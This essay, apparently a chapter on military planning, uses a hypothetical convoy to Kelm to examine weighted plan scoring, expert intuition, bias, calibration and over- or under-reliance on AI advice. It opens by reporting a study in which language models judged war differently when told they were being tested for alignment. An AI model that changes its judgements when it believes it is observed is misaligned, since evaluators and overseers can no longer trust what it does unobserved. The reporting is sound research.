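In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured this dependence. Twenty models rated from 0 to 100 their willingness to start a war after reading whether each of five factors, such as the chance of success or the number of civilian victims, was high or low. Chupilkin tried all 32 combinations ten times with each model, then repeated the runs with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, producing 12,800 judgements in total.

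The extra sentence in the instructions cut average willingness from about 21 to 7. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models, but when it was added, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. The facts about the war were identical, so the sentence had changed the models' implicit weights.

Choosing a road is a much smaller decision than starting a war, and the effect might be weaker for that choice. But a staff can test its own software with Chupilkin's method by submitting the two Kelm plans repeatedly, changing only the expected losses or only the arrival time, and seeing which changes reverse the recommendation.

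### Testing the weights

The simplest protection is to fix the weights before anyone sees the scores. The commander can do this during mission analysis, when approving the criteria, and write down a reason for each weight. If the commander will not accept losses above a certain level, that level should be a hard limit that rules out any plan expected to exceed it, because in a weighted total a high score for speed can make up for a very low one for safety.

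Once the scores are in, the staff works out how far the weights must move to change the winner. Subtracting option B's total from option A's gives:

A − B = (3 − 2) × speed weight + (1 − 3) × safety weight + (2 − 2) × supply weight

A − B = speed weight − 2 × safety weight

The river road therefore wins only if speed has more than twice the weight of safety. The weight for supply makes no difference, because both plans score 2 on it. With weights of 3, 1, 1, raising the weight for safety from 1 to 1.5 produces a tie, and the hill road wins with anything higher. With weights of 2, 2, 1, the weight for speed would have to double to 4 to produce a tie.

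The staff should test doubtful scores in the same way. With weights of 2, 2, 1, the two plans tie at 12 if the river road scores 2 for safety instead of 1. The safety score comes largely from the wargame, so it depends on how the intelligence officer or the AI played the fighters at the bridge.

The commander can then hear the choice stated plainly: "The river road is better only if speed matters more than twice as much to you as safety. If the engineers condemn the bridge, we have to use the hill road anyway."

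## How commanders decide from experience, and where bias enters

The Kelm commander may settle on the river road on Monday afternoon, before hearing the staff's comparison in the early hours of Tuesday. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two Swedish experiments in which 90 percent of participants committed to a plan before the official decision point.

An early choice may draw on real expertise or on a misleading memory, and the commander may not feel any difference.

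### Recognising a situation

The best-known account of expert judgement under pressure comes from interviews with fire commanders. Klein, the psychologist who led the research, describes it in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), a survey for the US Army. His team studied more than 30 difficult fires and 156 decisions, and the commanders made more than 80 percent of those decisions in under a minute. The researchers had expected them to compare at least a few options, but the commanders reported comparing none. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), one fire chief began his interview by saying "I don't make decisions", because he thought he was just following procedure.

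Klein's recognition-primed decision model explains how someone can choose a plan without comparing it with others:

1. The decision-maker recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind. This brings to mind which signs matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
2. The decision-maker imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular place.
3. If the response works in imagination, the decision-maker acts. If it has a flaw, the decision-maker tries to repair it, and if that fails, moves on to the next most typical response.

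Commanders aim to find the first plan that works, which may not be the best one. At Kelm, the commander sees a supply road, one bridge, a weak enemy and a deadline, and recalls an attack that once solved such a problem. The commander imagines infantry reaching the bridge at dawn, engineers looking for mines and the first loaded truck rolling onto the bridge. The river is high, so the commander adds an inspection of the bridge's supports. If the engineers condemn the bridge, the plan can't be repaired, and the commander considers the hills instead. An officer who had never seen flood damage to a bridge might have imagined the truck crossing safely.

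Experience also helps people notice when a situation is not what it seems. In one well-known case, a firefighter led a team into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than the firefighter expected. Without knowing why, the firefighter ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later because the fire was in the basement. Similarly, suppose scouts at Kelm find no mines at the bridge on Tuesday. Fighters who meant to hold the bridge would probably have mined it by then, so the commander should ask whether they have gone somewhere else.

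To test whether experts' first ideas are good, Klein's team gave 16 skilled chess players four difficult positions each. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves acceptable, or 16 percent. Of the players' 64 first ideas, 41 were acceptable, or 64 percent. That is four times the rate for random moves, but the grandmasters would still have rejected more than a third of the first ideas. Unlike chess players, commanders also often can't see all of their opponent's forces.

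In later studies of tank platoon leaders, brigade planners and others, the model accounted for 50 to 95 percent of experienced people's decisions. Much of this evidence depends on people's memories of their own thinking, which Klein admits can be unreliable. For example, someone who spent two seconds comparing options might not remember doing so.

According to Klein, recognition suits experienced people who have little time, unclear goals and changing conditions. Comparing options suits novices, and anyone who has to justify a choice, settle a disagreement or do a lot of calculation. The Kelm commander is in a hurry, but also has to work out truck loads and explain the risks to the division.

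### Planning methods built on the model

Klein and John Schmitt, a retired US Marine officer, turned the model into a staff procedure called the Recognitional Planning Model. The commander sketches one plan at the start, alone or with a few officers, and can ask the staff for ideas if the mission is unfamiliar. The staff looks for flaws, works out the details and wargames the plan. They develop another plan only if the first fails or someone finds one that seems much better. Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, developed a similar method called Planning Under Time-pressure.

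One argument for these methods is that staffs already work this way. *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) reports that researchers classed 60 percent of decision strategies in a British command exercise as recognition-primed and 2 percent as classical comparison. *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures* (Bryant, 2005), a review for Canada's defence research agency, reports that expert teams drift from the official process towards intuitive planning. *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams* (Kardos and Chapman) reports much the same for five Australian teams working under time pressure. Three of those teams were civilian, though, so people may plan this way because they are short of time rather than because they are experts.

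Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, also argues that officers using the old Swedish method gave too little attention to understanding the situation. They instead worked out three detailed plans for a whole battle, although the enemy's reactions would soon make the details obsolete.

Supporters say that the new methods make planning 20 to 30 percent faster without making the plans worse. The 20 percent is an increase in planning tempo, found in a Swedish experiment with division-level planning groups. A staff that plans 1.2 times as fast saves about 17 percent of its planning time. The 30 percent is a saving in time, but it is an estimate by participants in a two-week trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2003. One staff used the new method in that trial, and no second staff planned the same missions in the usual way. For Kelm's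 16 hours, the Swedish figure would mean a saving of two hours and 40 minutes, and the American one four hours and 48 minutes.

Thunholm reports that the new method produced plans as good as the old method's in one experiment and better in the other. Officers were also more confident in decisions they made with the new method, which may have been a drawback where the plans were no better. Thunholm was testing his own method, however, and the presentation does not give the number of officers who took part.

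At Fort Leavenworth, participants noticed they tended to rush through mission analysis to get to the plan, and went back to listing tasks and assumptions, as the standard process requires. A staff that starts from one plan can give it more attention, but may take longer to notice that the plan solves the wrong problem.

Another difficulty, raised in *The 7-Step Model*, a US Army monograph from 2004, is that promotion keeps moving officers into jobs where they have less relevant experience. The monograph therefore recommends that junior leaders continue to learn the full process and that the Army add the recognition-based method to its doctrine. Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the armed forces* reports that Sweden was still using Thunholm's method in 2021. Wallin's *Rethinking military planning* notes that lower tactical levels use it most. Officers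 at those levels probably meet similar problems more often.

### The case for simple rules

An expert may not be able to say which signs led to a decision, but researchers can sometimes work out the most important ones and turn them into a rule that less experienced people can learn.

Banks and colleagues asked six instructors at the British Army's Infantry Battle School how a platoon should secure a road junction so that a convoy could pass. They wrote 32 versions of the scenario, varying 14 facts such as visibility and the number of gunmen. For each version, the instructors rated four actions: attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside fire support. The researchers sorted the average ratings into three categories: strong, medium and weak support. Three facts were enough to predict the correct category about 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. These were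 whether the platoon had a good approach, how strong the enemy was and whether civilians were present.

They then randomly divided 58 officer cadets and junior officers into two groups. One group spent about two hours learning the three-fact rule, while the other used the Army's standard method, which all of them already knew. The two groups' ratings were about equally close to the instructors'. Those using the rule found the task less mentally demanding but felt just as pressed for time.

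That is a good result for two hours' training. But "accuracy" here means agreement with six instructors, not success in battle. The test also used scenarios from the same set the researchers had used to build the rule. Each scenario described the enemy's strength, whereas the Kelm staff has only a sighting from Saturday.

Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, designed a rule for soldiers at checkpoints, in convoys and on patrol who must decide whether an approaching vehicle is a threat. They studied reports of 1,053 incidents in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009 in which the people in the vehicle were not hostile. Soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians in these incidents. They had relied mainly on whether the vehicle obeyed signals to slow down, stop or move aside. The new rule asks up to three questions:

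1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian, because suicide attackers usually travel alone.
2. If the driver is alone, does the vehicle ignore the signals? If so, treat it as a threat.
3. If it obeys, is there another warning sign, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as a threat, and otherwise as civilian.

The rule would have cleared the 890 vehicles with several occupants, which accounted for 183 casualties. It would have wrongly classed 78 lone drivers as threats. Counting each of them as a casualty gives an estimated fall in casualties from 204 to 78, or 62 percent.

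This estimate applies the rule to old reports, and nobody knows how soldiers would have used it. It assumes that there would have been no casualties in vehicles the rule clears, although 33 of the 204 casualties came from incidents that went no further than warning shots. Among lone drivers who ignored the signals, the estimate rises from ten casualties to 74. The researchers also could not measure how many attackers the rule would have stopped, because reports of the seven successful attacks contained little beyond the damage. They acknowledge that an enemy could respond by putting two attackers in a car.

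Simple rules can do well when there are few comparable past cases to learn from, as is usual in military planning. A method that weighs 14 facts has to estimate the importance of each, and with little data it may mistake coincidences for patterns. Keller and Katsikopoulos cite a comparison across 30 datasets in which, with plenty of past cases, the best complex method was right 82 percent of the time and the best simple rule 78 percent. With few cases, the figures were 76 and 75 percent.

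### Four ways experience can distort a plan

People tend to think something is likely if an example comes easily to mind. The Kelm commander vividly remembers one successful rush on a bridge, but may know little about the rushes that failed under other officers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, links this kind of error to the saying that generals prepare to fight the last war. Once officials have identified a danger, they may overestimate the chance of meeting it again.

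Anchoring affects estimates as well as choices. If a report on Saturday puts about 100 fighters near a bridge and scouts count 20 on Tuesday, the staff may still estimate 80, because it starts from the old number and adjusts too little. Some fighters may be hiding, but the staff would need evidence to add 60 to the scouts' count.

People also look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and explain away evidence that conflicts with it. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) describes a helicopter crew on a border patrol over snow. The crew could not find some of the bunkers marked on their map, and decided that snow had covered them. When the hills looked wrong, they blamed the shadows. They landed in what they thought was friendly territory, and an enemy rocket killed one of them.

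In another example, a commander defending a port expects an attack from the south. The enemy in the south then destroys a bridge on its own route and moves some of its forces north. The commander may be wrong about the attack, or the enemy may be trying to deceive him. Deception is common in war, so the second explanation is reasonable, but a commander who treats every contrary report as deception can never discover that he is wrong.

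Overconfidence makes the other three errors harder to correct, because people who feel certain see little reason to check. Friedman recounts that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior members of the Bush administration assumed US forces could easily stabilise the country and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks.

Klein objected in 1997 that much of the research on bias used artificial laboratory tasks, and that experienced people working in their own field did not show the same errors. A large study of national security officials has since tested part of this claim.

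### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated officer says they are 90 percent sure of each of 100 statements, about 90 of the statements will be true. Researchers need many judgements to tell whether a commander is well calibrated, because an unlikely result can happen in any one battle.

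Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners. The participants were attending advanced courses in Canada, Norway and the United States, and at NATO's defence college. In each survey, they estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Some statements were forecasts, but most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

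Statements that participants rated 90 percent likely to be true were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Participants were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, as 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though these questions may have been harder.

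The participants also tended to favour whichever answer the question suggested. Some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, while others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to such pairs of questions added up to 110 percent instead of 100. At Kelm, asking "Are the fighters still at the bridge?" may therefore produce a higher estimate of the chance that they are there than asking "Have the fighters left?"

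The Brier score measures how costly such errors are. For each statement, it is:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. An officer who says 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when wrong. If such statements are true 57 percent of the time, the average score is:

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

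| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average if 57% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.354 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.246 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

An officer who admitted ignorance by saying 50 percent would score much better than one who said 90. Across all the questions, the participants' average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time. The statements they rated as more likely were more often true, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A good score alone does not make an adviser useful, however, because an intelligence officer who answered "50 percent" to every question would beat most of the participants without giving the commander any information.

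These surveys measured quick intuitions, not command decisions. Participants had no staff, no intelligence reports and less reason to take care than they would in a real operation. More deliberate work can produce the opposite error, underconfidence, which Friedman notes was found in a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The survey results matter most for decisions that commanders make quickly, and for first impressions that shape later analysis.

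### When experience deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying its errors. In a joint article in 2009, they agreed that trust in intuition should depend on two conditions, not on how confident the person feels. The surroundings must be regular enough that the same signs usually mean the same thing, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through practice and prompt feedback.

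Commanders meet these conditions for some judgements but not for others:

| Judgement at Kelm | Are the surroundings regular? | Has the commander had prompt feedback? | How far to trust experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a column takes on gravel | Yes | Yes, after every march | A lot |
| Whether a company is too tired to attack | Fairly | Often, within a day | A fair amount |
| Whether the flooded bridge will hold | Yes, but the damage may be hidden | Rarely | Little, so ask the engineers |
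| Whether the villages will admit the escort | Only for someone who knows them | Only from earlier dealings | Depends on who is judging |
| Where the fighters will go next | No, because they adapt | Late or never | Little |

Situations that follow regular patterns can still be uncertain. A good card player loses many hands but learns which bets pay off over time, and a commander may similarly learn that reconnaissance before an attack usually helps. But a brigade commander may open only a few defended roads in a career, and so has far fewer chances to learn than a card player, who sees hundreds of hands.

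Commanders can also draw the wrong lesson from success. The commander's earlier rush captured the bridge, but perhaps that enemy had no mines and a slower advance would have worked just as well. The commander saw the result at once but never found out whether speed had caused it.

### How a commander's bias reaches the software

The commander's memories can influence planning software's output even though the software does not have them, first through the initial guidance. If the commander asks for "the fastest way to seize the bridge before the enemy mines it", a language model may return five well-written plans that all use the river road. A request for "ways to get 20,000 gallons of fuel to Kelm by noon on Thursday" also allows plans that use the hills or boats. The staff can submit both requests and see which options appear only in the second set.

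Feedback narrows the options further. Suppose the software offers ten plans, five using the bridge and five using the hill road. The commander rejects four of the hill plans, and the software replaces them with variations on the six that remain. Since five of those six use the bridge, the next set will probably contain eight or nine bridge plans. After another round, the hill road may disappear. The commander may then take the results as independent support for the bridge, when they only reflect the commander's own choices. Keeping the original ten plans on file would show how the options narrowed.

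Records of past decisions carry the biases of earlier commanders. In a hypothetical database of 40 road openings, commanders rushed the bridge 30 times and succeeded 24 times. Software that learns from their choices will treat a rush as normal. If it learns from the results instead, it will find an 80 percent success rate for rushing, but commanders probably chose to rush when the bridge looked sound, so that rate would be a poor guide to a bridge weakened by a flood. The records may also leave out plans that commanders rejected, so the software cannot learn whether those would have done better.

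A program trained on the instructors' ratings from the British Army experiment could probably reproduce most of them from three facts. It would also copy any mistake the instructors shared, and a test that used their ratings as the right answers would not reveal the mistake.

### Remedies and their evidence

In 1997, Klein wrote that nobody had shown that training could reduce bias. There is now better evidence that it can, though most of it concerns judgements in surveys and exercises. The simplest remedy is to write down probabilities and check them later. At Kelm, the intelligence officer could record on Monday evening: "70 percent chance that the fighters are still within two kilometres of the bridge; scouts to check by noon on Tuesday." A few such entries prove little, but a year of exercises would show whether the officer's 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time.

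Thunholm rejected numerical probabilities for battlefield planning because officers usually lack the experience to assign them meaningfully. The survey results support his doubts about the accuracy of such numbers. But judgements described as "almost certain" were also wrong about a third of the time, and errors are easier to measure when the estimate is a number. Officers should test their first numbers rather than feed them into an elaborate calculation.

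Feedback can help quickly. Friedman had some participants spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read it. Almost all the improvement came from greater caution, not better knowledge. The trained group still did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the survey. Friedman also cites a one-hour online course and a set of six videos that improved forecasters' and analysts' judgements.

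Independent estimates help when people disagree. Suppose three officers privately write down their estimates of the chance that the fighters are still at the bridge, and the answers are 90, 60 and 30 percent. The average is 60 percent.

| | Average of the three officers' scores | Score for the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The fighters are there | (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.22 | 0.16 |
| The fighters have left | (0.81 + 0.36 + 0.09) ÷ 3 = 0.42 | 0.36 |

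The combined estimate's Brier score is 0.06 better than the officers' average score, whether or not the event happens, and it can never be worse than that average. If the commander speaks first and all three officers then say 90 percent, the benefit disappears. The officers should therefore write down their estimates before the commander gives an opinion. They should also explain large differences, because the officer who said 30 percent may have seen a report that the others missed.

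A staff should also estimate the chances of several possibilities together. In 2002, US analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges. There was evidence for this, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests comparing both explanations could have reduced the analysts' bias. The Kelm staff could put the chance that the fighters are at the bridge at 40 percent, in the hills at 35 and elsewhere at 25. The numbers must add up to 100, so raising one means lowering another.

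The last remedy is a premortem, which means imagining that the plan has failed and asking why. During the trial at Fort Leavenworth, the staff insisted on doing one in every round of planning and moved it earlier each time. Most participants found it useful, but the trial did not test whether it improved their plans.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related exercise in an experiment. They spent 90 minutes teaching 29 US officers to question assessments they felt sure about and to look for other explanations, while a comparison group of eight officers received no training. On some problems, the trained officers' judgements came closer to those of experts, and they did not become less confident overall. The training sometimes stopped officers from clinging to an assessment and sometimes from abandoning one too soon. It did not significantly increase the number or overall quality of their arguments.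 The comparison group was also very small.

A premortem at Kelm might take ten minutes. The chief of staff says, "It is three o'clock on Thursday and the hospital has no power. What went wrong?" Everyone writes an answer before anyone speaks. One officer might write that the fuel arrived on time but nobody had brought a pump to move it into the hospital's tank. The staff can still add a pump to the convoy.

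## Weighing AI advice: accepting too much or too little

A staff that has learned to question its own plan still has to decide how much to question the software. Suppose the planning software at Kelm warns early on Tuesday that the bridge will not hold a loaded fuel truck. The warning is based on an old inspection and the height of the river, and no engineer has seen the bridge yet. The staff can act on the warning or ignore it.

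### Four outcomes, two errors

| | The bridge would fail | The bridge would hold |
|---|---|---|
| **The staff follows the warning** | The convoy takes the hill road and arrives (correct use) | The convoy spends three extra hours on gravel for nothing (automation bias) |
| **The staff rejects the warning** | A truck goes into the river (algorithm aversion) | The convoy takes the fast road (correct rejection) |

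If software warns that a bridge is unsafe, wrongly rejecting the warning would put a truck in the river, while wrongly accepting it would delay the truck by only three hours. If the software calls the bridge safe, wrongly accepting its advice is the more dangerous mistake. A general instruction to be careful with AI therefore doesn't help officers decide which mistake to avoid.

Now suppose three staffs each receive 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

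| How the staff treats advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all advice | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Follows 50% of all advice | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Checks it, then follows 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The staff that follows half of all advice has less automation bias than the one that follows nearly all of it, but five times as much algorithm aversion. The staff that checks advice has the least automation bias, yet it rejects correct advice as often as the staff that follows nearly all of it. An experiment therefore has to measure both errors. It also has to test whether people can tell good advice from bad, because low automation bias may only mean that they ignore the AI.

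### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) counted both errors, accepting too much AI advice and accepting too little, among 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. It compared the cadets, who took part in May 2025, with 702 civilians from a 2022 survey of nine countries. The civilians were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

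Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden.

After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

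The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same error, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
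| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, in 3.9 percent of all rounds compared with 9.0 percent. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, it misled cadets about one time in 12 and civilians nearly one time in five. These estimates allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it.

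The figures of about 45 percent are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues class them as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, so a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and had no reason to switch, did not count as following right advice.

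A rough calculation suggests that the share of helpful advice the cadets refused depends on how accurate their first answers were. About half of their 516 rounds, or 258, should have had right advice, and the cadets did not switch in 229 of them. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of the 258 were already right. The advice could have helped in the other 59 rounds, and the cadets refused it in 30 of those, or about half. If time pressure had cut their accuracy to 60 percent, they would have refused it in 74 of 103 such rounds, or about 72 percent.

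The same calculation for the civilians, using their practice score, gives a refusal rate of about 80 percent. The two groups may therefore differ more than the nearly identical headline figures suggest. Both groups probably rejected a lot of useful advice, but the experiment does not show that they did so equally often.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some refusals may also reflect confidence in the first answer rather than distrust of the AI. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which suggests that many were simply reluctant to change their minds.

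Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as "extensively" tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. In this experiment, however, both advisers were right only about half the time. The cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser's quality, which would be sensible only if such claims were usually true.

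### From cadets to commanders

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't separate education from other differences. The cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent was barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to trust their own answers. The gap between the groups remained after controlling for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and neither factor clearly predicted who would make the error.

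The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The researchers argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But the task also measured how people respond to something described as AI, and what "AI" means to many people may have changed. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have trusted it either more or less than those surveyed three years earlier.

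The participants were cadets with an average age of about 22, who had never commanded a brigade. An experienced commander might be better at spotting bad advice, or might be more attached to a first idea. The cadets also had a picture and a guide to check the advice against, and there was always a right answer. The Kelm staff can check a warning about the bridge by sending engineers, but they have no such guide for checking a recommendation to use the hill road. That recommendation combines the state of the bridge, the mood of the villages and a guess about the fighters.

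The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine gives no warning, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. This kind of automation bias may matter more in planning, because AI drafts of mission analysis failed mostly by leaving things out. If a draft's list of risks omits a bridge, for example, the officer reading it has no advice about the bridge to reject.

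### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored their background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background to distrust AI, and people with a little to trust it too much because they did not yet know its limits.

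The results broadly fit this. People with the least background changed their answers in response to AI advice roughly 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people were better at spotting bad advice, or only that they changed their minds less. It is also an estimate for the top of the scale, where there were few people. The study compared different people at one time, so it does not show that an introductory AI course would make an officer overconfident, or that a longer one would correct this.

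At Kelm, the officer who has used a chatbot for a month may therefore need more supervision than the one who has never used one. A headquarters could check this by recording which advice each officer accepts or rejects, and whether that advice later proves right or wrong.

### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey, separate from the aircraft experiment, that asked experienced officers about trust. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including how precise the AI was, who regulated it, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

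On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was higher with international regulation than with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. The highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Which other countries used the technology made little difference.

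These officers did not defer to AI automatically, but the survey recorded their responses to descriptions and did not observe how they used advice. An officer may report little trust in software and still accept its figures because nobody has time to redo them. One respondent wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That attitude could lead an officer to check advice carefully or to reject good advice.

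Israeli researchers studied a task closer to an actual decision, though it involved targeting. *Black Box Warfare*, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution (2026), describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system that supports strike decisions. The experiments had 2,015 military participants in total, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

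Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias in these experiments and warns that they are a single study with clear limits. Participants preferred human sources, but this does not necessarily mean they rejected correct advice. A participant who hesitates to approve a strike that could kill many civilians may be making a good decision, whatever the source of the advice. Extra detail made people treat the two sources more alike, which is an improvement only if the AI deserved as much trust as the officers.

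In an Australian experiment, neither the presence nor the accuracy of labels like those an AI system would add significantly changed how often trainee officers chose correctly whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The stranger carried a weapon in some films and a phone or camera in others, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

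The trainees could see the person for themselves and had been told the labels might be wrong. A sample of 81 may also be too small to reveal a modest effect. The Kelm staff cannot see the bridge from headquarters, so they might rely on software much more than someone watching a film would.

### A war game and a warship

There is less evidence about planning, and much of it is anecdotal. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game about operations in the Pacific that a team on a staff course at the US Army War College played on 18 July 2025. The organisers initially discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier experiments. Once the organisers allowed it, the team immediately asked for a solution from Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

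The AI's plan looked sound but ignored the limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised it could not work, but one still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

The first plan anchored the team, and the player who still defended it after the flaw was found showed automation bias. But this was one team using a model that is now old, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. A team without AI might have become just as attached to a bad plan from a confident colonel. A newer model might also have stayed within the limits, although players could be less likely to notice violations by a model with a better record.

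Another exercise, on 1 July, showed that people and AI can overlook the same thing. Students training as Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan raised the question of Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot make the leap needed in an unfamiliar situation. One exercise with GPT-4o cannot establish that this is true of later models. The lead facilitator had noticed that students stopped discussing Taiwan once it left the news, so the AI failed to correct a gap that people already had.

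The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, may have contributed to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, over the Persian Gulf in 1988. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

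An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives almost the reverse account. It says that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it, partly because its display was complicated. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that earlier decisions about how to develop the software contributed to the accident, alongside human error. Both accounts could be partly true if the system held correct data but presented them in a way that a frightened crew misread.

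The two accounts of the *Vincennes* incident lead to opposite lessons. The crew might have needed to trust the machine more if they rejected a correct identification, but less if they accepted a false one. A better display could help in either case. The incident is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about how far to trust AI.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Navy manages automation in Aegis with how the Army manages it in Patriot, an air-defence missile system involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents on both machine and human failures, and say that the practice of leaving Patriot on its automated settings contributed. CSET concludes that training, doctrine and procedures can reduce or worsen automation bias, and that accidents remain possible even when an organisation works to prevent them.

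### Write a human estimate first

An officer can write down an answer before opening the AI's, as in the review of an AI-written mission analysis. At Kelm, an engineer could write, "From the photographs, I think the bridge will hold. I am 70 percent sure. Scour around the middle pier would change my mind." The engineer includes the last sentence because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, so writing one down could increase algorithm aversion while reducing automation bias.

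Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before taking it to AI, but did not test this. In the West Point experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group. The experiment shows that some people still follow wrong advice after giving their own answer, but not whether more would have followed it if they hadn't answered first. The July game also suggests that a period without AI may not be enough. If the team had written down its available ships, aircraft and supplies during that period, it could have compared the list with Donovan's plan in minutes.

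### Show the tested error rate

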